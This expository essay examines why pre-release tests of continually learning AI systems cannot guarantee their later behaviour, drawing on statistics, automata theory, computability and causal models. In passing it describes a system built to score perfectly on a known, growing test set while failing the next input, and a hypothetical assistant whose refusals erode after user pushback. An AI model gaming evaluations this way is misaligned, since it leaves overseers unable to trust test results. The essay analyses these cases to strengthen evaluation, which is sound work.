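# What tests of a continuously learning system can and cannot show about its later behaviour

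## What a test measures when the system keeps learning

Before a developer releases an AI system, testers give it a set of inputs, record the outputs and count how many are wrong. Buyers, regulators and the developer then use the results to predict how the system will behave in use. This prediction assumes that the system people use is the same one the testers examined. For most AI models, this has been close enough to the truth. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes the usual sequence as train, freeze, evaluate, deploy. After training, the developer fixes the model's weights (the numbers, set in training, that determine how it turns an input into an output), then tests and releases that fixed model.

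Continual learning removes the "freeze" step. The term covers any mechanism that makes a deployed system's later behaviour depend on what it encountered in use. A mail filter may adjust to what its user marks as junk, and a chatbot may keep notes on a customer from one conversation to the next. *Continual Learning in Practice* (Diethe, Borchert and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Amazon, says that checks made at deployment become invalid as time passes. It proposes "progression testing", which means rerunning the checks as the data evolve. The paper is mostly concerned with changes in the world while the model stays fixed. When the model itself changes, earlier test results can mislead even if the world has stayed the same.

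### State and update rule

Write $x$ for the input, $y$ for the output and $z$ for the internal state, meaning everything inside the system that affects its next output: weights, stored memory and current context. The output is a draw from a probability distribution,

$$y \sim p(y \mid z, x).$$

It is a draw because many systems, language models among them, choose their outputs partly at random, so that one system can give two answers to one question. After the output comes some feedback $r$, which might be a correction, a click, an error message or nothing at all. An update rule $U$ then produces the next state:

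$$z_{t+1} = U(z_t, x_t, y_t, r_t).$$

This notation slightly simplifies that of *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories* (Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, May 2026). A test before release examines a snapshot, the system with its state held at $z_0$. In use, each copy follows its own trajectory $z_0, z_1, z_2, \dots$, and two copies that start out identical diverge because they interact with different users. In a frozen system, $U$ returns the state it received, and the distribution of outputs depends on $x$ alone.

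The second equation does not imply that a change in $z$ will change any output. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026), a survey of agents that store their experience, notes that a changed store, a retrieved record or a higher score on a single task can each occur without any durable change in later behaviour. For a system to count as having learned, the survey requires a gain that persists despite delay and interference, can still be revised and transfers beyond the remembered episodes. Unchanged outputs also do not prove that the state is unchanged, which matters more for testing.

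### Context, memory and weights

Pacchiardi and colleagues sort continual learning by the part of the state that changes.

| Level | What changes in use | How long the change lasts | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Nothing | – | A model that handles each query separately |
| CL1, in context | The text of the current session | Until the session ends | A chatbot that takes earlier turns into account |
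| CL2, storage | An external store that the system writes to and reads from | Across sessions | Memory features, files that an agent edits |
| CL3, parameters | The weights, or the structure of the agent | Across sessions | Training on feedback from users |

A product can combine several levels, and it can learn separately for each user or centrally for all of them. By this classification, an ordinary chatbot with fixed weights is a continual learner, but only within a conversation. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative counts only changes to the weights, for the practical reason that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. That is a good reason to treat the levels differently when something has gone wrong. The broader definition is more useful for prediction, because a stored note can change later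 answers as surely as a changed weight can.

Learning in the weights is the least settled of these. Some of it is already sold commercially. Inc. Russia describes a startup called Trajectory, whose platform collects data on how well a customer's model performs at work and retrains the model automatically. Other work is early research. The Rio Times' *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights* (2026) covers an experiment in which a model with 27 billion weights edited some of them. Its best edit raised accuracy on 490 held-out maths problems from 57.2% to 63.8%. Each session began again from the original weights, so the experiment tested only single steps from $z_0$, not a trajectory. The newspaper had found no independent replication by late November 2026.

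Scheduled releases are different because the developer changes the system's state once, deliberately, and testers can examine the new version before users get it. Pacchiardi and colleagues exclude such releases from their definition, along with one-off fine-tuning (extra training on a narrower set of examples) that a user starts.

Frequent releases blur the boundary between a series of separate versions and continual learning. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) contrasts the usual named release every few months with the practice at Cursor, a maker of programming tools, which trains its code-suggestion model on which suggestions users accept and reject. Rolling out a version and collecting the data for the next step took 1.5 to 2 hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes a similar loop for Cursor's larger coding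 model, with a new version as often as every five hours. The company runs each version through its test suites and deploys it if it finds no significant regressions. Each version is a small release with its own test, but over a month the process looks much more like continual learning, because what users accept in the first week shapes the model they get in the fourth.

### Three questions for one test record

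A test record is a list of inputs and outputs, all produced at $z_0$. People want to use it to answer three questions, and it provides very different evidence for each.

1. How does this snapshot answer the inputs in the test?
2. How does this snapshot answer similar inputs that the test left out?
3. How will a later state answer either?

When outputs are random, one correct answer doesn't establish how the system behaves even on a tested input, because it is only one draw from $p(y \mid z_0, x)$. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) therefore repeats its prompts, collecting 9,000 outputs per model from 90 prompts, or about a hundred each. A result of "no failures" is also meaningful only once the testers have defined a failure, and the paper reports failure rates under three definitions. The strictest counts only harmful outputs, a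 wider one adds failures to refuse, and the widest adds gibberish.

Testers can use statistics to generalise to untested inputs without having to say which inputs resemble which. If they draw their test cases at random from the distribution of inputs in use, the result applies to that whole distribution, including the cases they didn't test.

### What a clean test establishes

Let $q$ be the probability that the snapshot fails on a case drawn from use. This is its risk, with every failure counted as a loss of one. The probability that $N$ independent draws produce no failure is $(1-q)^N$. After a clean run, the 95% upper bound on $q$ is the value at which a clean run would have had only a 5% chance:

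$$(1-q)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad q = 1 - 0.05^{1/N} \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} = \frac{2.996}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

The approximation, known as the "rule of three", uses $\ln(1-q) \approx -q$, which is accurate for small $q$. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%, a tester needs $\ln 0.05 / \ln 0.999$ clean trials, which rounds up to 2,995. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) gives the same number for software that reads critical fields in financial documents.

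The 95% describes the procedure, which would produce a clean run this long at most one time in twenty if the true rate were 0.1% or more. To say there is a 95% probability that the rate is below 0.1%, we would also need to estimate how likely various rates were before the test.

The rule has long been used outside AI. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommended it to surgeons reporting operations with no complications. Sixty operations without a complication are compatible with a complication rate of 5%. Nuclear engineers use the same reasoning, and Bishop and Povyakalo (2016), in *Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand*, set out its conditions. Testers put the computer-based protection system of the Sizewell B power station through 5,000 simulated emergencies to support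 a claim of at most one failure in a thousand. The argument requires that the tests follow the distribution of real demands, that the runs are independent with respect to the cause of failure, and that someone can detect every failure. Independence is a reasonable assumption for such a protection system because operators normally reset it after each reactor shutdown, so the software always starts from the same initial state. A system that learns in use has no such reset, so this reason for assuming independence does not apply to it.

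The requirement about the distribution matters even for a frozen system. Bishop and Povyakalo give an example with 3,000 tests without a failure, spread over five classes of demand. One class received only six tests because it was expected to make up 0.2% of use. If that expectation is right, the upper bound on the failure rate is 0.1%. If the class turns out to make up 10.2% of use, the bound rises to 4%, because six tests without a failure can exclude only failure rates above about 39% for that class, and 39% of 10.2% is 4%. Such a difference between the cases in testing and the cases in use is called distribution shift.

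Even when every condition holds, the bound applies only to the average failure rate, so a small class of requests could still fail every time. A class that makes up 0.05% of use has a 22% chance of never appearing in 3,000 draws. A low failure rate can also still mean many failures. According to Jain, Cursor's code-suggestion model handles over 400 million requests a day. At that volume, a 0.1% failure rate would mean over 400,000 failures a day.

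Clean tests are still useful, and *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) argues against dismissing them as worthless. Kaur asks how far a clean result should shift the odds between a given harm rate and half that rate. With 520 prompts, the size of the safety benchmark AdvBench, a clean result favours 0.5% over 1% by a factor of nearly 14. It favours 0.05% over 0.1% by a factor of only about 1.3, which is very weak evidence. A clean test can therefore be good evidence against common failures in the snapshot, given enough independent trials from the right distribution.

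### A filter that learns from appeals

In the next example, the system's state changes. A filter keeps a score for a certain request and blocks the request while the score is at least 0.5. The score starts at 0.9. Users can appeal a block, and each successful appeal multiplies the score by 0.9.

| Successful appeals | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.900 | 0.810 | 0.729 | 0.656 | 0.590 | 0.531 | 0.478 |
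| Output | block | block | block | block | block | block | pass |

In the notation above, the score $z$ determines the output, and $U$ multiplies $z$ by 0.9 after a successful appeal and otherwise leaves it unchanged. Suppose that testers ran 3,000 independent trials on the filter as released, including several with this request, and that every output was correct. They could validly infer from the rule of three that the failure rate was below 0.1%. For this request the true failure rate at release was zero, so even three million trials would have produced no failures. But all the trials ran at a score of 0.9, so the bound applies to $q(z_0)$. Users after the sixth appeal face $q(z_6)$, and the trials provide no evidence about it.

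More trials of the same sort would not have helped. A black-box test uses only inputs and outputs, and the filter outputs "block" both at a score of 0.9 and at 0.531, when the request is one successful appeal from passing. A second filter with the same starting score and no update rule would have produced an identical record, an example of the general result that finite tests underdetermine behaviour. Even a tester who included appeals would have recorded only blocks if they had stopped after five successful ones. A tester who could inspect the score and the update rule could calculate that the request will pass after the sixth successful appeal, since $0.9 \times 0.9^k$ first drops below 0.5 at $k = 6$. They still could not predict the date, which depends on how often users appeal and how often they win, so one copy of the filter may pass the request within a week while another goes on blocking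 it for years.

The change is not necessarily a fault, since someone upheld six appeals and the request may have been harmless all along. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a more worrying case, in which an imagined coding assistant learns from user satisfaction. Users push back on its refusals, many for legitimate reasons, and over thousands of conversations it refuses less and less. The original test results no longer describe how it handles refusals, even though nobody has attacked the assistant.

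An obvious response is to test sequences. *Continual Learning Bench* (2026) tests systems on ordered series of problems, lets them update as they go, and changes the environment partway through some series. A series with six successful appeals would have exposed the filter. But 3,000 problems in one series are evidence about only one trajectory. By the rule of three, it would take about 3,000 independent trajectories, all clean, to show that the chance of a trajectory that long going wrong is below 0.1%.

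### What "similar" means

In the filter example, the request that passed was exactly the one the testers had tried. Users seldom repeat a test input exactly, so most predictions also rely on how similar a new input is to a tested one. Similarity can be measured by counting changed letters or by comparing meanings, but the two methods often give different results. Inserting "not" adds three letters and reverses an instruction, while a paraphrase can replace every word and still ask for the same thing.

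A small distance $d(x, x')$ between two inputs does not by itself guarantee a small difference between $p(y \mid z, x)$ and $p(y \mid z, x')$. It would if the difference in outputs could never exceed some constant times $d(x, x')$, but a hard threshold rules out any such constant. For example, a filter that blocks requests scoring above 0.5 will block one that scores 0.501 and pass a nearly identical one that scores 0.499. Kaur cites earlier work in which language models' safe behaviour also failed to carry over between prompts with the same meaning but different structure, and says a test is valid only if good results extend beyond the particular prompts in it.

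Similar states do not guarantee similar behaviour, and neither do similar inputs. The scores 0.531 and 0.478 are close but have opposite outputs. Pacchiardi and colleagues, who want to train monitors that forecast how a learning system will develop, acknowledge that such forecasts assume small differences in state or input lead to small differences in later behaviour. Chaotic systems violate this assumption because tiny initial differences grow exponentially, which is why long-range weather forecasts fail even though the governing equations are well understood. They call a similar regime "plausible" for continual learners, and their evidence supports no stronger claim. A single pair of trajectories that start close together and then diverge is enough to demonstrate this sensitivity, but ruling it out requires a guarantee over every state the system could reach, including untested ones.

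## Proofs that past responses do not fix later ones

A guarantee about a learning system has to cover states that nobody has tested. Four arguments, from philosophy, automata theory, computability theory and the theory of causal models, show why a record of past responses can't provide that guarantee by itself. They differ mainly in what the tester can use: a fixed record, a machine to experiment on, the complete program, or an agent that the tester knows is good at a known task.

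### One record, two rules

David Hume gave the oldest of these arguments in *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (1748). He argued that every inference from past cases to future ones assumes that the future will resemble the past. Logic cannot prove this assumption, because nature could change tomorrow without contradiction. Experience cannot prove it either, because concluding that nature will stay regular from the fact that it has been regular so far already relies on the assumption. Hume did not want people to stop making such inferences, but he thought habit was the only basis they could have.

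Nelson Goodman made the problem harder in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). Even if the future does resemble the past, we still need to know in which respects. Goodman picked a future date and called a thing "grue" if someone examines it before that date and it is green, or if nobody examines it before then and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the record fits both descriptions equally well. But if all emeralds are green, the first one dug up after the date will be green, and if all emeralds are grue, it will be blue. Examining more emeralds before the date doesn't help, because each new one fits both descriptions.

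A natural objection is that "grue" is an artificial word because its definition mentions a date. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one learns first, since people who grew up with "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" would need a date to define "green". His own answer was that we rightly prefer words with a history of successful predictions. This describes our practice well but does not prove that it will keep working.

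A better reason to expect emeralds to be green is that their colour comes from their chemistry, which does not depend on when a jeweller first looks at them. Similarly, a frozen AI system cannot start answering differently after a thousand uses, because it has nowhere to keep count. A continual learner can keep count in its internal state. The filter in the previous section follows the rule "Block until the sixth successful appeal, then pass". This rule has the same form as "grue", which seems like wordplay when applied to emeralds, but it is an ordinary rule to build into a machine.

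In practice, too, different rules can produce the same record, even in systems that do not learn during use. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier experiments in which predictors with similar validation scores behaved differently under stress tests that simulated deployment. It also cites work on trained agents that could still navigate when their surroundings changed, but used that ability to pursue something that had only coincided with the reward in training.

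The "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert published in the 1990s, put a number on the problem. Suppose there are $n$ possible inputs, each with a yes-or-no answer, and testers have recorded the answers to $m$ of them. Then $2^{n-m}$ different rules agree with the whole record. Pick any untested input $x$ and any prediction $\hat{y}$ for it. Exactly half of the surviving rules $f$ disagree with the prediction:

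$$\frac{1}{2^{n-m}} \sum_{f} \mathbf{1}[f(x) \neq \hat{y}] = \frac{1}{2}.$$

If a rule gives "yes" or "no" for each of ten inputs and seven answers have been recorded, eight possible rules match those answers. Four of the eight give "yes" for the eighth input, even if all seven recorded answers were "yes". Averaged over the eight rules, predicting that the pattern will continue is no more accurate than predicting that it will reverse.

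This applies to a system that learns if each pair of a question and a date counts as a separate input. A test before release covers only pairs with the release date. Every pair with a later date is untested, even if its question was in the test.

The reply is that the calculation gives every rule equal weight, which is a very strong assumption. It amounts to deciding each untested answer by a fair coin toss, so nobody could learn anything from the record. The world doesn't seem to be like that, and learning works because learners favour some rules over others, such as simple ones or ones that stay the same over time. I think this reply refutes the claim that the theorems show prediction is hopeless.

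The assumptions come from outside the record of past responses. For a frozen system, the most important one comes from its engineering, which keeps the weights the same. For a learning system, it has to come from knowledge of the update rule and of what the system will encounter.

### Experiments on a sealed machine

A tester might learn more by choosing the inputs than by accepting whatever record exists. Edward Moore studied this case in *Gedanken-Experiments on Sequential Machines* (1956). His machines have a finite number of internal states and no randomness. The current state and the input together determine the next state. The experimenter cannot open the machine but can choose each input based on earlier outputs, continue for any finite time, and use several identical copies.

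Moore proved that for any machine and any finite experiment, there is another machine that would have given exactly the same results but behaves differently in some further experiment. If the longest run in the experiment has $k$ inputs, we can build such a machine by adding a counter that goes up to $k$ to the original. The new machine answers as the original does until the counter is full, and then answers differently. A longer experiment would distinguish the two, but it would not rule out a machine with a larger counter.

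The argument works only if the rival machines can keep getting bigger. If the experimenter knows that the machine has at most $n$ states, large counters are ruled out. Moore showed that a finite experiment can then identify the machine's behaviour, provided that every state is reachable from every other. If two machines with $n_1$ and $n_2$ states behave differently, some sequence of at most $n_1 + n_2 - 1$ inputs reveals the difference. For example, suppose one machine has one state and answers "no" to every press of a button, while another has seven states and answers "no" six times and "yes" from then on. The formula gives seven presses, which is the fewest that can tell these two machines apart.

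Chow (1978), in *Testing Software Design*, turned this idea into a method for checking software whose control structure one can model as a finite-state machine. The testers have a design with $n$ states and assume that the program has at most $m$. Each test combines three pieces:

1. a sequence of inputs that takes the program through one of the transitions in the design;
2. a sequence of up to $m - n$ further inputs, to reach any extra states that the design doesn't mention;
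3. a sequence that helps to tell the design's states apart.

If the testers run all the combinations and the program passes, it behaves as designed, provided that it has no more than $m$ states. For a design with $n$ states and $k$ possible inputs, the number of tests can reach about $n^2 k^{m-n+1}$, so each extra state that the testers allow for multiplies this maximum by $k$. A design with ten states and ten inputs needs up to 1,000 tests if the program has no extra states, and up to 100 million if it might have five.

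The method also requires the machine's transition table to stay the same during the test. A learning system can meet this requirement only if the testers count everything it might learn as part of its state, which makes the number of states enormous. A model with 27 billion weights stored at 16 bits each has 432 billion bits of weights alone, which in principle allow $2^{432{,}000{,}000{,}000}$ possible settings.

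Even much smaller systems are too large to test exhaustively. Suppose a system's answer depends in some unknown way on its last 40 yes-or-no inputs. There are $2^{40}$ possible input histories, or about 1.1 trillion, and trying each one once at 1,000 histories a second would take about 35 years. Testers could cut this time by up to a factor of 40 by letting the histories overlap in one long run, but if the system remembered six more inputs, that would cancel the reduction, because each extra input doubles the number of histories.

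Most of these tests are needed because the response depends on past inputs "in some unknown way". If the testers knew that only the number of "yes" inputs mattered, they would have 41 cases to try instead of 1.1 trillion. As with the no-free-lunch theorems, an assumption about the kind of rule supports conclusions that no feasible amount of testing could support alone. But testers can't establish that assumption from the outputs, since a system that satisfies it for all the tested histories may violate it for another.

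### When the test changes the system

Each input in Moore's experiments can move the machine to a new state, so an experiment may destroy the information it was meant to collect. Moore found machines whose starting state nobody can determine from a single copy, even though for any two possible starting states, some experiment can tell them apart. A machine needs only three states to have this property. Moore compared it with the uncertainty principle in physics.

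| State at the start | Answer to question $a$ | Answer to question $b$ | State after either question |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | no | no | A |
| B | no | yes | A |
| C | yes | no | A |

Suppose the tester asks $a$ first and the answer is "no". The machine started in A or B, and question $b$ would have told the two apart. But the machine is now in A whichever state it started in, and will answer "no" to everything. Asking $b$ first causes the same problem with A and C.

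A learning system's past responses can fail to determine its later ones for mundane reasons. If a tester corrects a chatbot's answer and the chatbot stores the correction, the next test is of a different system. Even without a correction, the question itself may leave a trace in the system's memory.

Software testers can avoid this problem by saving a copy of the internal state before the test and restoring it afterwards. In the example, the tester asks $a$, restores the copy and asks $b$, and the two answers together identify the starting state. Restoring copies also lets testers try many histories from one starting point. The copy has to include the whole internal state, so restoring the weights while keeping the notes from the last session is not enough. Restoring the copy also can't undo effects outside the system, such as a file that an agent has changed on someone else's server. It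 doesn't reduce the number of possible histories either, so users can still produce one that the testers never tried.

### Reading the whole program

In the next argument, the tester has the complete program, including the update rule, and unlimited time to study it. Nothing relevant is hidden any more, so the remaining difficulty is computational.

The argument starts from the halting problem. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop. If such an algorithm existed, someone could write a program that runs the algorithm on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the algorithm predicts. The program would run forever if the algorithm predicted that it would stop, and stop if the algorithm predicted that it would run forever. The algorithm would be wrong about this program, so no such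 algorithm can exist.

Li and colleagues use this result to show that no algorithm can decide, for every system, whether it will keep its goal forever, even if the algorithm can inspect the system's code. For any program, they construct a system that begins with the correct goal and acts on it. At each step, the system also simulates one instruction of the program. If the simulated program ever stops, the system switches permanently to a different goal. The system therefore keeps its original goal forever exactly when the program never stops, so an algorithm that answered correctly for all these systems would solve the halting problem.

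*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) gives the example of a program that checks the even numbers from 4 upwards for one that is not the sum of two primes. If it finds one, it performs a forbidden action. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have been trying to settle since the eighteenth century. In tests of up to a million steps, the program never performs the forbidden action.

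In this example, anyone who watches an unsafe program for long enough will see the forbidden action, which proves it unsafe, but watching can never prove a program safe. Pérez-Acle shows that no other method of producing checkable evidence can prove safety for every safe program. If a system must eventually answer every request, finite evidence cannot in general confirm either compliance or violation, because an unanswered request may only need more time.

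*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) gives an example in which the test set grows along with the system. At stage $t$, the testers try the inputs $0, 1, \dots, t$, and the system answers all of these correctly and every larger input wrongly. The system gains one correct answer each time the test set grows by one input, so it scores 100% at every stage even though it would fail on the next input. The construction requires only a table of correct answers and a wrong default, and it doesn't use the theory of halting.

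The construction works only if the system's designer knows the test set in advance. Testers can defeat it by fixing the version under test and then drawing inputs at random from the distribution of use. If they find no wrong answers, the rule of three limits how common wrong answers can be in that version. The construction is still a reason for caution about published test sets that a developer reuses while updating a system.

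Gumbau Mezquita also considers systems that rewrite their own programs, and concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a system known to be safe will still be safe after its next rewrite. The argument uses Rice's theorem, which extends Turing's result to every non-trivial question about what a program computes. But the proof shows only that no algorithm can decide, for an arbitrary program, whether a rewrite leaves its status as safe or unsafe unchanged. Part of the difficulty is finding out whether the program was safe to begin with, and once we know that, the rest can be easy. In the paper's example, a program is "safe" if it answers every input, and the rewrite produces a program that answers at most one. Every program known to be safe therefore becomes unsafe, so an algorithm that always predicts "unsafe" is never wrong about these programs. The conclusion holds for some other rewriting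 rules, such as one that makes the new version misbehave on input $y$ if a given program stops within $y$ steps.

These results are narrower than their titles suggest. They concern an unbounded future, and they rule out a method that gives the right verdict on every system in a very broad class. Li and colleagues note that if the environment is fixed, as they assume, a tester can check any fixed number of steps by simulation. The theorem also does not rule out a method that may answer "don't know", or one that handles only a restricted class of systems. Developers choose their own update rules, and these results do not prevent them from choosing one they can analyse.

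Simulation can take a long time, though. Pérez-Acle proves that with a time limit everything becomes checkable, but that any checker that is always right must use essentially the whole limit on some program. For those programs, no shortcut is faster than running them. A deployed learner also doesn't have a fixed environment, because its inputs come from users. To cover everything that might happen, the tester would have to simulate every possible sequence of inputs, which for the 40-input system means a trillion histories.

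### An agent known to be competent

We usually know more about a system than that it is a program. If we know it is good at a particular task, we can rule out behaviour that would obviously fail at that task. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) worked out how much this lets us predict when the environment changes, in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*.

The agent acts as if it had a causal model, a set of equations for how each thing in its environment affects the others. It chooses the action with the highest expected score under this model. The agent is "grounded" in an environment if its model gives the correct probabilities for the consequences of every action there. The tester knows those probabilities from watching the agent try all the actions, but can't see the model.

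In the paper's main example, a medical AI chooses between treatments 0 and 1. The outcome also depends on blood pressure, recorded as a variable $Z$ that is 0 or 1. Patients come in five equally common types, which neither the AI nor the tester can observe. The AI must now treat patients who are taking a second drug, which sets $Z$ to 1 for everyone. The table gives the outcomes under two models that the AI might have, where 1 means a good outcome.

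| Patient type | Usual $Z$ | Usual outcome, treatments 0 / 1 (both models) | With $Z$ set to 1, first model | With $Z$ set to 1, second model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 / 1 | 0 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.4 / 0.6 | 0.2 / 0.8 | 0.8 / 0.4 |

The two models agree completely in the usual environment, where an AI with either one prefers treatment 1. Once the second drug is in use, an AI with the first model still prefers treatment 1, but an AI with the second prefers treatment 0. No amount of data from the usual environment could have shown which model the AI had.

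The data do limit the size of the disagreement. Bellot and colleagues define a preference gap, which here is the expected outcome of treatment 1 minus that of treatment 0, as the AI sees it. Types 1 and 4 already have $Z = 1$, so the second drug changes nothing for them. Treatment 1 is better for type 1 and the treatments tie for type 4, so these two types add $0.2$ to the gap. For the other 60% of patients, nobody has seen what happens when $Z = 1$. Treatment 1 might always be better or always be worse for them, so they could add anything from $-0.6$ to $+0.6$. The gap therefore lies between $-0.4$ and $+0.8$. In the paper's terms, treatment 1 has a worst case of $-0.4$ against treatment 0, and treatment 0 has a worst case of $-0.8$ against treatment 1. Both are negative, so the tester can't rule out either choice.

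The same reasoning shows when a tester can rule one out. Let $s$ be the share of patients who already have the value of $Z$ that the change imposes, and let $a$ be the average advantage of one treatment over the other among them. If $s$ is the same under both treatments and the AI knows nothing else about the patient, the tester can exclude the worse treatment exactly when

$$s\,a - (1 - s) > 0.$$

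This means that the AI still chooses the better treatment even if everything unobserved counts against that treatment. In the example, $s = 0.4$ and $a = 0.5$, which gives $-0.4$, so the condition fails. Since $a$ can't exceed 1, the condition never holds if half the patients or fewer already have the new value. If 90% of them have it, an advantage of about 0.11 is enough. The general theorem also covers an AI that has further facts about each patient. Its condition is exact too, because whenever it fails, some model that fits all the data makes the AI choose the other treatment.

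A tester can therefore make predictions from competence if the new environment is mostly familiar and the tester knows what has changed. If the AI learns only that something about $Z$ has changed, and the tester doesn't know how, the gap can be anything from $-1$ to $+1$, so the data rule out no value. Observing an agent that is grounded in several environments narrows the range.

Weaker assumptions about the AI widen it. If the AI's probabilities may be off by up to 0.1 (in total variation distance, the largest difference in the probability of any event), the two worst cases become about $-0.55$ and $-0.88$. The AI might also pursue its own measure of health instead of the official one. If at least 90% of the patients who are healthy by the official measure are also healthy by the AI's, the worst cases are $-0.64$ and $-0.82$. If no link between the measures is known, both fall to $-1$.

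This agent does not learn after the tester has observed it. Only the environment changes, and all the uncertainty is about which model the agent started with. Learning could make an agent's choices easier or harder to predict. An AI that treats enough patients on the second drug, and learns the true effects of both treatments, becomes grounded in the new environment, and anyone with the same data can then work out its choice. But an AI that learns from a narrow group of patients may become less accurate about the others. The bounds assume grounding, so they could then fail even in the environment where the tester first observed it.

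### How likely the bad case is

Each of these worst-case proofs shows that a system with a clean record and bad later behaviour can exist, but none gives the probability that a particular system is one. Gumbau Mezquita writes that the construction with growing test sets need not be likely to arise by accident, and that whether a deployed system ever fails this way is an empirical question.

Pérez-Acle reports some evidence on this from simulations with 2.2 million random programs and with programs built to defeat their checker, and concludes that the obstruction is "adversarial rather than typical". This suggests that arbitrary code will rarely run into the obstruction by accident. But random programs are a poor model of a system that learns from its users, because the feedback that changes such a system is far from random, and some of it may come from people who want a different answer.

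Suppose that each update to a system has an independent probability $\varepsilon$ of introducing a serious failure. After 1,000 updates, the probability of at least one is $1 - (1-\varepsilon)^{1000}$, which is 63% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.1% and 1% if $\varepsilon$ is 0.001%. A developer who releases a new version every five hours, as Cursor sometimes does, would reach 1,000 updates in about seven months. No number of tests before release can distinguish these two cases, because they all take place before the first update.

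## Why statistical confidence does not carry over to later versions

By the rule of three, if a system passes 3,000 tests without a failure, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000. Applying this bound to later use assumes that the system still fails at the rate it did when tested. An update can change that rate, so the tests no longer support the bound for the updated system.

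### The step that fails

The step is exchangeability, the assumption that one could shuffle the test cases and the later cases without changing their joint probability. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy it. Suppose that a tester runs $N$ cases and a user then supplies one more. If exactly one of these cases fails, it could be any of the $N+1$, and these possibilities exclude each other. Exchangeability makes them equally likely, so none can have a probability above $1/(N+1)$. One of them is the outcome that a buyer fears, in which every test passes and the user's case fails:

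$$P(N \text{ passes, then a failure}) \le \frac{1}{N+1}.$$

For 3,000 tests this is one in 3,001. The argument uses no facts about how the system works or what the inputs look like.

If the system updates itself after the last test, the tests were run in state $z_0$ but the user's case is run in state $z_1$, so it matters that the user's case comes last. If the system passes every case in $z_0$ and fails every case in $z_1$, the probability of 3,000 passes followed by a failure is 1. The argument requires exchangeable losses, and a loss depends on the state as well as the input, so the losses can fail to be exchangeable even if the inputs still are.

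Statistical confidence from a test can also fail to carry over when the inputs change, even if the system stays fixed. Ben-David (2012), in *Theoretical Analysis of Domain Adaptation*, points out that most statistical guarantees for learning assume an unchanged environment. The effect is easy to measure in conformal prediction, a method that gives a set of possible answers instead of one. It scores how badly each answer fits the input and keeps the answers that score no higher than a cut-off. The cut-off is chosen from labelled examples so that the set contains the true answer in, say, 80% of cases, a share called the coverage. If 99 labelled examples and one new case are exchangeable, the score of the new case's true answer is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking (assuming no ties), so it has an 80% chance of being among the lowest 80.

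Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026), in *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, set such a cut-off using ordinary images of handwritten digits, then altered the look of the images and added noise. Coverage fell from the intended 80% to 72% with mild noise, 37% with more and 24% with the most. Resetting the cut-off using labelled noisy images brought coverage back to 80%, but at the strongest noise level the prediction sets contained an average of 5.5 of the ten digits.

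After an update, testers can test the new state, which restores exchangeability until the next update. They can also treat each copy of the system as one case. If many copies learn from separate, independently drawn histories, and the testers try each copy once at the end, those copies are exchangeable with any further copy that learns in the same way. The result then applies to the procedure that produces systems from histories, but each trial requires one whole history.

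### The risk of a model and the risk of an algorithm

Luo and Barber (2024), in *The Limits of Assumption-free Tests for Algorithm Performance*, proved that this price is close to the lowest possible. They consider an algorithm $\mathcal{A}$ that takes $n$ training cases from a distribution $P$ and returns a fitted model $\hat{f}_n$. With a loss function $\ell$, the risk of the model is its expected loss on a new case $(X, Y)$:

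$$R_P(\hat{f}_n) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[\ell(\hat{f}_n(X), Y) \mid \hat{f}_n\right].$$

The risk of the algorithm averages this over all the training sets that it might have received:

$$R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A}) = \mathbb{E}_P\left[R_P(\hat{f}_n)\right].$$

A company that trains one mail filter and tests it on 3,000 new messages can estimate that filter's risk, $R_P(\hat{f}_n)$. Whether the same method would produce a good filter from another customer's mail depends on the method's risk, $R_{P,n}(\mathcal{A})$. Researchers often use evidence about one model to make claims about the method, for instance when they write that a method "performs well" after testing one model it produced.

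The tester has $N$ cases from $P$ and wants to certify that the algorithm's risk is below a threshold $\tau$. In a black-box test, as Luo and Barber define it, the tester

1. builds a data set from real or invented cases and picks a random seed;
2. runs the algorithm on it and receives a fitted model;
3. uses everything seen so far to build the next data set, and repeats this a finite number of times;
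4. returns 1 to certify the algorithm, or 0 to withhold the certificate.

The tester may examine every fitted model in full but cannot read the algorithm's code. Cross-validation is one such test. It splits the data into $k$ folds, trains on all but one, tests on the remaining fold, and averages the results over the $k$ choices. Reusing data this way does not replace independent data. Nachum (2026), in *Minimax Limits of k-Fold Cross-Validation via Majority*, studied algorithms that choose the rule with the fewest training errors. For these, the worst-case mean-squared error of the cross-validation estimate is at least of order $\sqrt{k}/n$, where $n$ is the number of data points, so it shrinks more slowly than $1/n$ if the number of folds grows with $n$.

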